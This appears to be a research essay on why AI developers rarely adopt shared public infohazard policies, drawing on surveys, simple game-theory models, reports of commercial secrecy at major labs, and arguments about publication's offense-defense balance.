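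Some of the categories depend on what the test finds. Developers would normally publish a study's main findings, but might withhold them if they confirmed a specific new biological threat. The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether developers should publish techniques for improving a model's performance during a test. Many were in favour, but because there was no consensus, the Forum recommended sharing the techniques only within trusted networks.

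The Forum described its guidelines as preliminary and general, and they do not bind its members. They apply only to biology evaluations, so they would not cover a faster way of training neural networks. The guidelines show that rival companies are discussing common rules for one kind of finding, but the companies are still some way from following a shared policy.

The Forum's labels could also lead to information being shared too widely by accident, because "private" is the strictest of its three tiers but the middle level at Conjecture and Apollo. A developer might send Apollo details of a model weakness marked "private", expecting only the few people working on it to see them, but under Apollo's definition all of its employees could know.

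### What silence can hide

*On closed-door AI safety research* lists reasons besides infohazards why safety work stays internal, including lack of time, the effort of preparing a paper and worries about contaminating data. A company might also hide a safety technique that would be too expensive to use, or avoid drawing attention to research that could bring bad publicity.

A failed search is stronger evidence against public adoption than against private adoption. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a laboratory has a 25% chance of having publicly adopted a policy, and that a search would find such a policy 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 6%. If the laboratory instead has a 25% chance of having privately adopted a policy, and private policies leave a visible trace only 20% of the time, the same failed search lowers the chance only to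 21%. Public adoption is therefore probably rare among the organisations in the table, but private adoption could be common.

Public evidence of adoption depends heavily on which organisations answer questions. Stein-Perlman asked AI companies about their safety practices in *Questions for labs*, and at one point had received substantive corrections or clarifications only from Anthropic. Its reply included two pieces of information that were not previously public. Anthropic may appear further along than its rivals partly because its staff reply to outsiders.

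Other evidence is hearsay. One forum participant recalled hearing that the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, was once developing an infohazard policy. The institute has since closed.

The search is also more likely to find some adopters than others. Conjecture, MIRI, Apollo and Orthogonal all belong to a community of alignment researchers who discuss infohazards openly, often in the same online forums. A company outside this community could have similar rules under another name, such as "research security" or "publication approval", and a search for "infohazard" would miss them.

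### What researchers supported in 2019

Surveys can show how many researchers would endorse such rules, even if their employers say nothing. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 524 completed at least part of the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019.

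Of these respondents, 59% agreed that machine learning institutions should practise pre-publication review, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. The survey described such review as a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing, so someone could agree with it and still oppose withholding anything. Support was higher among respondents who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it more priority.

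The result is now mainly of historical interest because the survey respondents answered three years before Conjecture published its policy, when OpenAI was still releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse. Only 17% of those contacted took part, so the 59% represents at most about 309 people, or a tenth of those contacted. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics and had less influential publication records, although Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of worrying response bias overall.

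GovAI (2026), a research centre on AI governance, lists a June 2023 survey in which 51 experts from AGI laboratories, academia and civil society overwhelmingly supported many safety and governance practices. Such a small group of leading experts cannot represent the wider field. No newer survey repeating the same questions was found.

Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Each respondent rated three items from a list of seven on a six-point scale. For a high-level description of the methods, 84% said researchers must share it every time, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

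These answers fit Conjecture's policy badly, because capability insights usually lie in the methods. Even a general description of a faster training technique could be enough to point a competent rival towards it. If 59% of researchers favoured pre-publication review and 84% thought a description of the methods must always be shared, at least 43% held both views. Those researchers might have welcomed a discussion of possible harms before publication, but a policy like Conjecture's would have meant withholding the description of methods they thought every paper must include.

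## Why do competition and publication incentives discourage adoption?

Researchers who think every paper must describe its methods have reason to dislike an infohazard policy. Their employers may not share that objection, because keeping a method secret can benefit them commercially. For a company, the harder part of publicly adopting a policy is giving up the freedom to decide case by case.

### The cost of withholding and the cost of being bound

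A company that discovers a cheaper way to train its models has an advantage for as long as its rivals don't know how. In a Tech Brew (2025) interview about a report on AI transparency, Robusto said developers might let their technical disclosures go out of date because there is "a large competitive advantage to be gained from secrecy", since competitors can pick up anything a company gives away. The incentive for secrecy should be even stronger for an unpublished training method.

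Suppose a large developer finds a method that cuts its training costs by a third. It will want to hide the details from rivals, use the method in every team, and tell investors and potential recruits how much it has saved. Rules like Conjecture's would help with the first aim but hinder the other two. Other teams could not use the method until everyone on the project agreed, and announcing the saving would probably count as a leak. Publishing the method later would require outside reviewers' approval.

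A published policy also gives critics a standard to apply. A company that releases a risky finding may then have broken its word, rather than only made a judgement that other people may dispute. Conjecture wanted this exposure, but a company that answers to shareholders and regulators may well see it as a liability, which it can avoid by following the rules privately.

Companies seem reluctant to publish internal rules even when the rules contain no technical secrets. In July 2025 more than 30 organisations and experts backed a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) reported that OpenAI was the only frontier company that published its policy. Rivals can't learn how to train a model from a whistleblowing policy, so trade secrecy can't explain why the others didn't publish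 theirs. Possible reasons include fear of criticism, fear of legal claims and inertia.

Navaie gives the fullest account of first-mover disadvantage in this area. A laboratory that adopts Navaie's code alone pays for documentation and for hostile attempts to replicate its results, and it loses time to infohazard reviews. Its rivals avoid these expenses and delays, and reaching new capabilities sooner helps them raise money, hire people and win customers.

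Most of those disadvantages come from the parts of the code that require openness and independent checking. The infohazard review is one of several requirements, and withholding a training method would, if anything, help the laboratory compete. The argument therefore applies to a policy like Conjecture's only to the extent that reviews, silos and silence about progress slow a laboratory down or hide its achievements.

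### A game between two laboratories

A simple model helps show when rivalry would block adoption. In it, two laboratories, A and B, each decide whether to publish an infohazard policy and commit to following it. All the numbers are invented.

When either laboratory adopts the policy, fewer dangerous insights spread, which benefits A and B by 3 each. The adopter also loses 4, of which 1 comes from withholding findings it would have liked to publish and 3 from being bound by the policy, which covers the reviews, silos, lost announcements and exposure to blame.

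In the last column of the table, each laboratory gains a further 2 if both have published compatible policies, because they can then exchange findings more easily.

| Who adopts | Payoffs without the exchange benefit | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | A 2, B 2 | A 4, B 4 |
| Only A | A −1, B 3 | A −1, B 3 |
| Only B | A 3, B −1 | A 3, B −1 |
| Neither | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |

Without the exchange benefit, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 3 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets −1 by adopting and 0 by refusing. A therefore does better by 1 if it refuses, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both refuse and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had adopted.

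A laboratory in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely praise the policy. It gains 3 whenever its rival adopts, so it has good reason to encourage adoption but no reason to go first. The model would therefore predict plenty of endorsement but no public commitments.

The exchange benefit changes A's best reply if B adopts. A now gets 4 by adopting and 3 by holding back, so it should adopt too. If B holds back, A should still hold back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it has two stable outcomes: both laboratories adopt, or neither does.

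The outcome depends on what each laboratory expects the other to do. If A thinks B will adopt with probability *p*, adopting changes A's expected payoff by 2*p* − 1, so A does better by adopting when it thinks B is more than 50% likely to adopt. Coordination is harder in larger groups. Suppose the exchange benefit appeared only once all ten laboratories in a field had joined. Even if each of the other nine were independently 90% likely to join, the chance that all of them would is only 39%, and a cautious laboratory would stay out. Conditional commitments, which take effect only when enough others sign, would remove the risk of adopting alone.

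More generally, let *b* be what a laboratory gains from its own adoption, *c* what it loses by adopting, and *e* the exchange benefit. If *c* is less than *b*, the laboratory adopts regardless of what its rival does. If *c* is between *b* and *b* + *e*, it adopts only if its rival does too. If *c* is greater than *b* + *e*, it never adopts.

Real laboratories can also withhold findings without publishing a policy, an option the table leaves out. Withholding the same findings privately would reduce A's payoff by 1 instead of 4. If B does nothing, A gets 2 from private adoption and −1 from public adoption. If B adopts publicly, A gets 5 and 4 respectively. A therefore does better by adopting privately in both cases. Public adoption becomes the better choice only if B also adopts publicly and the exchange of findings is worth more than 3, the amount A loses by being bound.

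This assumes that a laboratory follows an unpublished policy as faithfully as a published one, which is doubtful. If A would quietly drop its private policy whenever an announcement looked valuable, that policy protects B less than a binding one would.

Laboratories also make these choices year after year, and this repetition can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both laboratories have adopted the policy and A is tempted to stop following it. If A stops, its payoff is 3 a year instead of 2 until B notices and stops as well, after which both get 0. Let *d* be the weight A gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. If B notices after *k* years, A does at least as well by keeping to the policy when *d* to the power of *k* is at least one third. This requires *d* to be at least 0.33 if the delay is one year and at least 0.69 if it is three years. B will see at once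 if A publishes a hazardous paper, but may take years to notice that A has stopped separating its projects or has begun telling its partners more.

### Which game do laboratories face?

How much an organisation would gain from easier exchange matters most, and this probably varies widely. A small alignment group that needs advice from specialists elsewhere might gain much from compatible rules. Large developers work hard to keep their knowledge from rivals, so easier exchange of training methods is of little use to them and could even harm them. They have more reason to exchange findings about misuse, because they gain nothing from a rival's ignorance of it.

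The value of withholding a method also depends on how much it slows other laboratories. If rivals would find the same method within months, withholding it achieves little. If each adoption were worth only 1 to each laboratory instead of 3, with no exchange benefit, joint adoption would leave both with −2, and refusing would be better for them both jointly and individually. An outsider who saw both refuse could easily mistake this for a prisoner's dilemma.

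Better evidence on the drawbacks of these policies would help too. Laboratories could ask candidates who turned down offers whether limits on publishing influenced their decision. They could also record how long reviews take and how often a policy stops them from announcing something.

Conjecture adopted a policy first, and if adoption were an assurance game, other laboratories should have followed once they saw it. Four months later none had done so publicly, and Apollo Research followed only in July 2023. The delay seems more consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, or with organisations expecting little benefit from adoption. But this evidence is weak, because Conjecture was young and small, some readers disliked parts of its policy, and many alignment groups may have had few capability insights to protect.

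### Two reasons for the same silence

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 gave no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

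OpenAI also planned to give further technical details to outsiders, who could advise it on how to weigh both concerns against the scientific value of openness. This partly resembles the outside review that Conjecture wanted. But in the report, OpenAI did not name the advisers or promise to follow their advice.

Most of what OpenAI left out of that report would help others build more powerful systems, so a policy written purely for safety might have removed much the same material. But adopting such a policy would also have limited what OpenAI could say about its next model, when its commercial interests might have favoured saying more.

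Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave a similar pair of reasons, saying that the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Conjecture expected to find infohazards in training methods, and in 2023 Anthropic cited safety as its reason for not publishing capabilities research. In 2026 it used training information as an example of commercial sensitivity. The two statements are compatible, since a training method can be both dangerous and commercially valuable, but they show how easily an organisation can give one reason in place of the other.

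Google DeepMind's restrictions are more plainly commercial. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that tougher vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish studies of the laboratory's AI work. The report drew on accounts from seven current and former research scientists, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

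Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini model look worse than others. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. Nolan's (2026) summary of the reply, in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, includes no denial of the embargo.

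The reported criteria overlap only partly with those of an infohazard policy:

| Finding | Would a commercial review hold it back? | Would an infohazard policy hold it back? |
|---|---|---|
| A new, cheaper training method | Probably | Yes, if the policy covers capability insights |
| A test in which the company's model does badly | Possibly | No, unless the test reveals a way to cause harm |
| News that the company already uses a published technique for faster training | Only if it helps a rival | Yes, under Conjecture's rules |
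| A way to misuse a rival's product | Not because it helps the rival | Yes, if the policy covers misuse |

The embargo also shows that a large laboratory can run a pre-publication review. DeepMind already had people vetting papers, required several approvals, and imposed a standard delay. Asking those reviewers to consider harm to others would be a modest addition, but publishing the criteria and promising to follow them even when they hurt the business would be a much bigger change.

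### What a company loses by publishing less

Infohazard policies are usually expected to meet resistance because publishing brings a company credit and recruits. Nolan quotes a former DeepMind engineer who recalled that most people who joined before ChatGPT had thought they were joining a research laboratory. People with that expectation might well resent a rule that stops them from publishing.

The figures on departures come from Zeki Data, a British data company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of hiring for these jobs across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%.

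Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. The data do not show that the rules caused anyone to leave. The ratio could have fallen because more people left or because the company hired fewer, and other things changed over the same period. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from rivals, falling morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

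Recruitment patterns are a further reason to doubt that limits on publishing strongly deter recruits. Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, yet 25% of those who left DeepMind in the preceding 12 months joined it, compared with 21% who joined Meta and 14% who joined OpenAI. In 2025, Anthropic also hired 22 people for every one who left, by far the best ratio of the four companies.

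DeepMind might have done even better with looser rules. People may also accept restrictions they knew about when they joined but resent ones introduced later. A better test would be whether DeepMind researchers whose papers the reviewers delayed or blocked were more likely to leave than colleagues whose papers were approved.

Large companies may now lose less credit when they don't publish. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that Big Tech firms had become less dependent on top AI conferences for citations and visibility. Researchers at a small alignment group lack a large company's reputation and still depend on papers to show funders and future employers what they can do.

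A company that withholds its methods also loses outside scrutiny. Other researchers cannot find mistakes in methods they have not seen, or build on them. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, asked how anyone could tell, without that scrutiny, whether AI companies' claims were true and reproducible.

### If companies already publish little, is a policy redundant?

In July 2026 Ioannidis and colleagues posted a preprint on bioRxiv, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. They searched for papers from all 317 AI companies that had been unicorns (private companies worth more than $1 billion) between 1998 and 2025, and counted only papers whose first or corresponding author worked for the company. 许 (2026) reported the results for a Chinese science newspaper in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*.

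More than half of the companies had no qualifying paper. The rest had produced 2,077, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints. The companies' papers made up about 0.1% of all AI papers published in 2025. The top 5% of firms received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees, only eight people had published five or more qualifying papers.

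The study left out blog posts and technical reports. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told 许 that many AI companies use these to announce models and release code or data, because peer review can take months or years. The GPT-4 report was a company technical report, as were many other documents that rivals have learned from. The sample also includes only private start-ups, so the study doesn't cover publishing by Google, Meta or Microsoft.

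Larger samples of papers show a milder decline. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, which measured funding instead of affiliation, found that the industry-funded share of AI papers rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, then fell by 14%, which would put it at roughly 9.5%. Both shares could have fallen because academics published more, even if no company published less.

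Commercial reasons can explain much of this silence. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, said that drug companies can patent what they publish, while AI companies often gain little by disclosing technical advances. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, cited Google's 2017 paper on the transformer as a cautionary example. The paper introduced the design behind today's language models, and Google patented parts of it, but nobody paid Google for them. One current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the lab releasing that paper now.

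An infohazard policy could be useful even to a company that publishes no papers, though its managers might reasonably question the need for one. Findings can also leak through conversations, shared documents and careless announcements, and staff take what they know to their next job. Most of the people who left DeepMind for other large laboratories presumably knew something useful about how it trains its models, whatever its reviewers had decided about their papers.

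A company that withholds a method because it is profitable may publish it once it stops being profitable, or sell it to anyone who will pay. An infohazard policy would require the company to consider first whether the method was still dangerous. Commercial secrecy may protect the public in the meantime, but only while the company's interests happen to match the public's.

Keeping research secret does not guarantee slower progress, because a company can use a secret method to build a more powerful model of its own. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought that AI research could speed up the development of harmful models whether companies published it or kept it secret.

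### Who controls what outsiders publish?

Negotiations with outside evaluators offer a rare chance to compare what AI companies say about openness with the contract terms they seek. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

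The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices might take proprietary information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Another person told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

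According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), until at least 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published, though Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

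On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR had worked under a compromise for an earlier 2026 report on risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

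The talks concerned evaluations, and the account of the companies' demands rests on anonymous sources, but similar demands could also obstruct a shared infohazard policy. Conjecture wanted trusted outsiders to vote on publication. Laboratories with a shared policy would probably want some of the same outsiders, so that similar findings were treated similarly. Those reviewers would see unreleased methods from several competing companies, and a company that won't let an evaluator work for two laboratories at once is unlikely to accept them.

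Outside reviewers under an infohazard policy would be less threatening than independent evaluators in one respect. Conjecture's reviewers could stop the company from publishing something, whereas an independent evaluator can publish things a developer would prefer to keep quiet. A large developer might find a veto easier to accept, especially over methods it did not want to publish.

### Which of these reasons are documented?

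Most of the evidence so far comes from secrecy, publishing and evaluation in general. Much less of it is about infohazard policies themselves.

| Reason for not adopting publicly | Direct evidence about infohazard policies | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Harder recruiting and less outside feedback | MIRI named both as drawbacks in 2018 and adopted its rule anyway | Documented as an expected cost |
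| Slow or burdensome reviews | Readers of Conjecture's policy objected to its procedure, and Navaie counts review time as a cost | Documented as an objection |
| Publishing the criteria could itself do harm | An Anthropic employee said in 2023 that describing in detail what the company regards as safe would be irresponsible | Documented as one company's reason for keeping details private |
| First-mover disadvantage | Navaie's argument, which concerns a broader code | Inferred |
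| Lost announcements and exposure to blame | The text of Conjecture's rules, and companies' reluctance to publish other policies | Inferred |
| The policy looks redundant | None | Inferred from low rates of publication |

None of the organisations discussed here appears to have said publicly that it declined an infohazard policy because of its competitors. That is only weak evidence against the competitive explanation, because a company that declined for that reason would gain nothing by admitting it.

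Competition explains why some organisations have not adopted shared policies much better than it explains why others have not. It gives OpenAI or Google DeepMind a clear motive to keep their rules private and flexible. But much of the support for Conjecture's policy seems to have come from alignment researchers, many of them at small non-profits with no products or investors. Their reasons for praising the policy without adopting it may have been more practical. Someone would have had to draft the rules, persuade colleagues to accept them and run the reviews, all to protect capability insights that the organisation might rarely produce.

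## What reasons do critics give against a common policy?

An organisation may also decline a shared policy because it thinks the policy would do harm. Secrecy keeps findings from people who could defend against misuse as well as from people who would commit it, and it requires someone to judge which findings are dangerous. Critics also doubt that findings will stay secret, since other researchers may make the same discovery.

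### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

In computer security, researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker first and tell the public later. They expect publication to help defenders more than attackers. Many AI researchers borrowed this reasoning in 2019 when they criticised OpenAI for delaying the release of GPT-2. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether this reasoning holds for AI.

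An attacker gains little from a paper if they would have made the same discovery themselves or learned it from other attackers. They also gain little if they can't understand the paper or lack the money and skills to use it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe called the "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it. Who falls in that zone depends on what the researchers release. Code mainly helps less skilled attackers, trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model, and a strong new insight can help even very capable groups.

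Defenders may already know the finding or be unable to use it. How much they gain also depends on how many people would start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it. Much of the difference between fields comes from whether solutions are available and how widely they spread.

| Finding | Is there a good defence? | How would the defence spread? |
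|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Through automatic updates |
| A way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key (2003) | Only replacing the master-key system | One building at a time |
| A way to make a new virus | Sometimes none (HIV had no vaccine in 2020) | Only once someone develops a treatment |
| A way to enrich uranium (1960s) | No adequate defence against nuclear bombs | There is little to spread |
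| A way to imitate a person's voice | To stop treating a voice as proof of identity | Through a change in everyone's habits |

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026 are probably more like the master keys than the ordinary software flaws, because replacing an algorithm across the internet takes much longer than patching one program.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI research to favour defenders less than computer security research does, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. Recognising people by their voices is a useful habit, so nobody can simply patch it like a software flaw.

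Automatic detection offers only partial protection. Grover, a model built at the University of Washington to generate fake news, could also help detect it. But after its developers filtered out the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. Detecting fake voices on the telephone could require surveillance of ordinary calls and would sometimes flag real people. Large platforms such as Facebook employ many AI researchers, who could probably discover a useful defensive insight without waiting for someone to publish it.

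Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse on balance in "a significant fraction of cases". They reasoned from comparisons between fields and had no count of how often published AI research had led to harm. They were also writing when fake text was the main worry. AI now also helps people attack software, and patches may work well against those attacks, so the balance between publication's harms and benefits probably varies as much within AI as between AI and other fields.

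Two papers from 2026 show researchers deciding case by case what to publish. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) limits the details that would help someone build such a worm. Its researchers also informed the Canadian government of their results, but they planned to release their test environment. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how people can manipulate what AI search tools cite. Its researchers published partly because companies already sell this service, so would-be manipulators can buy the know-how while defenders lack measurements. They withheld their templates for generating the content.

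Both teams released evidence of the threat but withheld tools, and a common policy could require the same. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests going further in biology, where the balance may not favour openness, and proposes a range of "structured access" arrangements that let scientists collaborate while limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. The benefits of publication to defenders are therefore a good argument against blanket secrecy, but not against a common policy.

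The framework fits capability insights less well because Shevlane and Dafoe dealt mainly with deliberate misuse, while Conjecture mainly feared developers who would use a faster training method as intended. Shevlane and Dafoe suggested extending their analysis to careless users, where much of the defence would involve fixing the technology itself. Safety researchers would then be the defenders, and the question would be whether a finding speeds up their work more than everyone else's.

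In 2020 a participant in an alignment forum proposed a rule for deciding whether to publish a result. Suppose safety and capability research are racing towards two thresholds, and nobody knows where either lies. A result is then worth publishing if it adds more safety per unit of capability than the field's future research will on average. If the field adds one unit of safety for every ten of capability, publishing a result that adds one for every five improves the odds that safety research reaches its threshold first. Nobody can measure such units, but the rule explains why publishing a finding that speeds up AI can still be sensible, and why two groups with different expectations of the field can disagree about the same paper.

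### Who decides what is dangerous?

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggested that most disputes about openness stem from three disagreements: whether misuse of published research is a worse risk than the concentration of power in a few rich laboratories and countries, whether withholding research works, and whether much more dangerous systems will arrive soon enough to justify preparing now. The case for preparing is stronger than it was in 2019, when the model in dispute was GPT-2, but the other two disagreements remain.

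Even alignment researchers disagree widely about how much to keep secret. One forum post argued that ideas about AI should generally stay in private conversations between trusted alignment researchers. Another researcher thought the alignment community was slowing itself down by keeping too much secret. Experience does little to resolve the disagreement, because someone can misjudge what is hazardous for years without finding out.

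In September 2020 an alignment researcher called for a public debate to produce common guidelines. The researcher noted that organisations might already have internal policies but did not discuss or coordinate them. One reader doubted that anybody could write good rules in advance, since new insights are by definition unexpected. The reader preferred to discuss each case with a few senior colleagues.

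The researcher replied that guidelines could at least direct attention to the right considerations, and suggested rating a finding on three scales:

- how far it goes towards supplying something that AI still lacks
- how practical it is, from an abstract idea to a working method
- how surprising it is, from a combination of known ideas to something out of the blue

On the scales, a practical and unexpected method that fully solved a major problem would rate as most hazardous. But reviewers need a list of what AI still lacks to use the scales, and the researcher acknowledged that such a list might itself be an infohazard. If the organisations kept the list secret, others would find it hard to debate or adopt the guidelines.

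More general criteria are safe to publish but resolve fewer cases. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote a 2019 statement in which Google says it considers the scale of benefits and harms, how unique the work is, and the options for mitigation before sharing research. Two careful reviewers could apply these criteria to the same paper and reach opposite conclusions about whether to share it.

Another participant in the 2020 discussion argued that it would be unwise for the AI safety community to set semi-public guidelines on what to withhold without consulting the wider field, whose work the guidelines would affect. Rules imposed from outside also tend to make researchers defensive.

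The researcher answered that the guidelines were for their own work and for any colleagues who wanted them. Most of the wider field did not share the researcher's view of the risk, and those were the people from whom the researcher wanted to withhold findings. This answer is fair for a voluntary arrangement between alignment groups, which can keep their own findings secret without anyone's permission. It fails for a policy that is also meant to bind large developers, because many of their researchers would have to accept rules based on a view of AI they reject.

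A proposal from December 2023 avoids the need for common criteria. Researchers would keep quiet about anything a colleague had told them and considered hazardous, even if they thought the colleague's view of the risk was absurd. They could still discuss what they already knew or later worked out for themselves, so nobody could stop them from discussing a familiar topic by declaring it an infohazard. Under one refinement, someone who would have made the discovery a week later would have to keep quiet for only a week.

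Under this rule, telling someone a secret makes them no more likely to spread it, so colleagues with different views could talk safely. One reader worried that a third party could forbid people to discuss someone else's research. The proposer replied that only the person who shared the information would have that power. Another reader thought the rule was just ordinary confidentiality. It differs a little, because people who conclude that a danger isn't real may feel free to disregard secrecy based on it.

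One practical weakness of the rule is that a hint can steer a researcher, who may then sincerely believe they made the discovery independently. The rule also covers only information received from others. Two laboratories could adopt it and still disagree about the harder part of a common policy, which is whether to publish their own findings.

### Can "infohazard" become an excuse?

A company has an incentive to call bad news about its own product too dangerous to publish. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Ezell and Bucknall drew on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to classify how firms can obstruct outsiders' understanding of risk. Firms can influence which research is done, control who sees the results, influence how much people trust the evidence, and avoid acknowledging a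 risk.

A firm could use a false infohazard claim to control who sees the results, or to avoid acknowledging a risk by saying that even discussing it would be irresponsible.

*On closed-door AI safety research* describes a related practice, "safety hoarding", in which a company delays publishing important safety research for commercial reasons. The company might want customers to see it as the only safe laboratory, or it might expect stricter laws and hope to be the first able to comply. The post's author was confident that the large developers keep some safety research internal but much less sure why, and thought that more mundane reasons, such as lack of time, probably explained most of it.

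The post includes mixed staff accounts of how freely OpenAI published safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, who worked there, said that it published most of its research relevant to existential risk. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risk. A former policy researcher at the company said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

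At Anthropic, one employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another later described researchers as "generally very free to publish". The author gathered these impressions informally from a few people. The impressions support the claim that companies withhold safety work, and that OpenAI sometimes does so to avoid bad publicity, but none describes a company falsely calling a result an infohazard.

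Better evidence of hoarding comes from the self-driving car industry. The post cites interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues, published in April 2025, in which people in the industry said that safety knowledge is a competitive advantage and that this is a reason not to share crash data. If AI developers behave the same way, they will duplicate one another's safety work, and some will release models that a rival's unpublished technique could have made safer. Outside researchers will also neglect problems because they wrongly assume the companies are already working on them.

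Sometimes a company would withhold the same research whether it honestly considered it an infohazard or wanted to hoard it. A reader of the post pointed out that much of the companies' safety research is on scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people struggle to check, and that this work is also useful for capabilities.

Whittlestone and Ovadya argued that established institutions to govern publication would make it harder for laboratories to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. A company without a policy can cite safety without explaining its decision, whereas Navaie's code would require it to give the public a log entry and someone to appeal to.

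This reply works only for policies that outsiders can check. If several companies adopted Conjecture's rules, which allow a secret project's existence to be kept from the public, they would have a more respectable excuse for secrecy without being any more accountable. A common policy could guard against the worst abuse by requiring companies to disclose that a test had found a serious danger, even if they withheld the details.

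Secrecy makes risks harder to judge, even when it is kept in good faith. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that data relevant to chemical and biological risks from AI are often classified, especially when they concern states' use of AI. Governments may therefore have to make public rules about dangers without being able to show the evidence.

### Will somebody else publish it anyway?

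After OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, two master's students at Brown University replicated it and published their version. They wanted to show that withholding the model was futile because a malicious actor could easily replicate it too.

Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that researchers should consider attackers' ability to make a discovery themselves when deciding whether to publish it. But they thought researchers should disregard the possibility that other researchers would publish it, and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten laboratories hold the same dangerous finding and each expects another to publish, all ten may publish something that none of them wanted made public. This is a reason for a common policy, but such a policy helps only with groups that would follow it.

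Secrecy has limited effect because outside groups may make the same discovery themselves. Suppose ten such groups each have an independent 10% chance of making it in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 65%, and the average wait is about a year and a half. With only two groups, the chance is 19% and the average wait is more than five years. A delay that long could be very valuable if people use it to prepare defences. But as AI systems take on more research, more groups will be able to make a given discovery, and delays will probably shorten.

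The value of secrecy also depends on whether progress comes from many people or from rare individual insights. In 2023 an alignment researcher argued that almost all fields advance through many people building on one another's work, so confining ideas to a small trusted circle would slow the search for safety techniques. The circle would also have too many secrets to assess, and it would exclude most future contributors.

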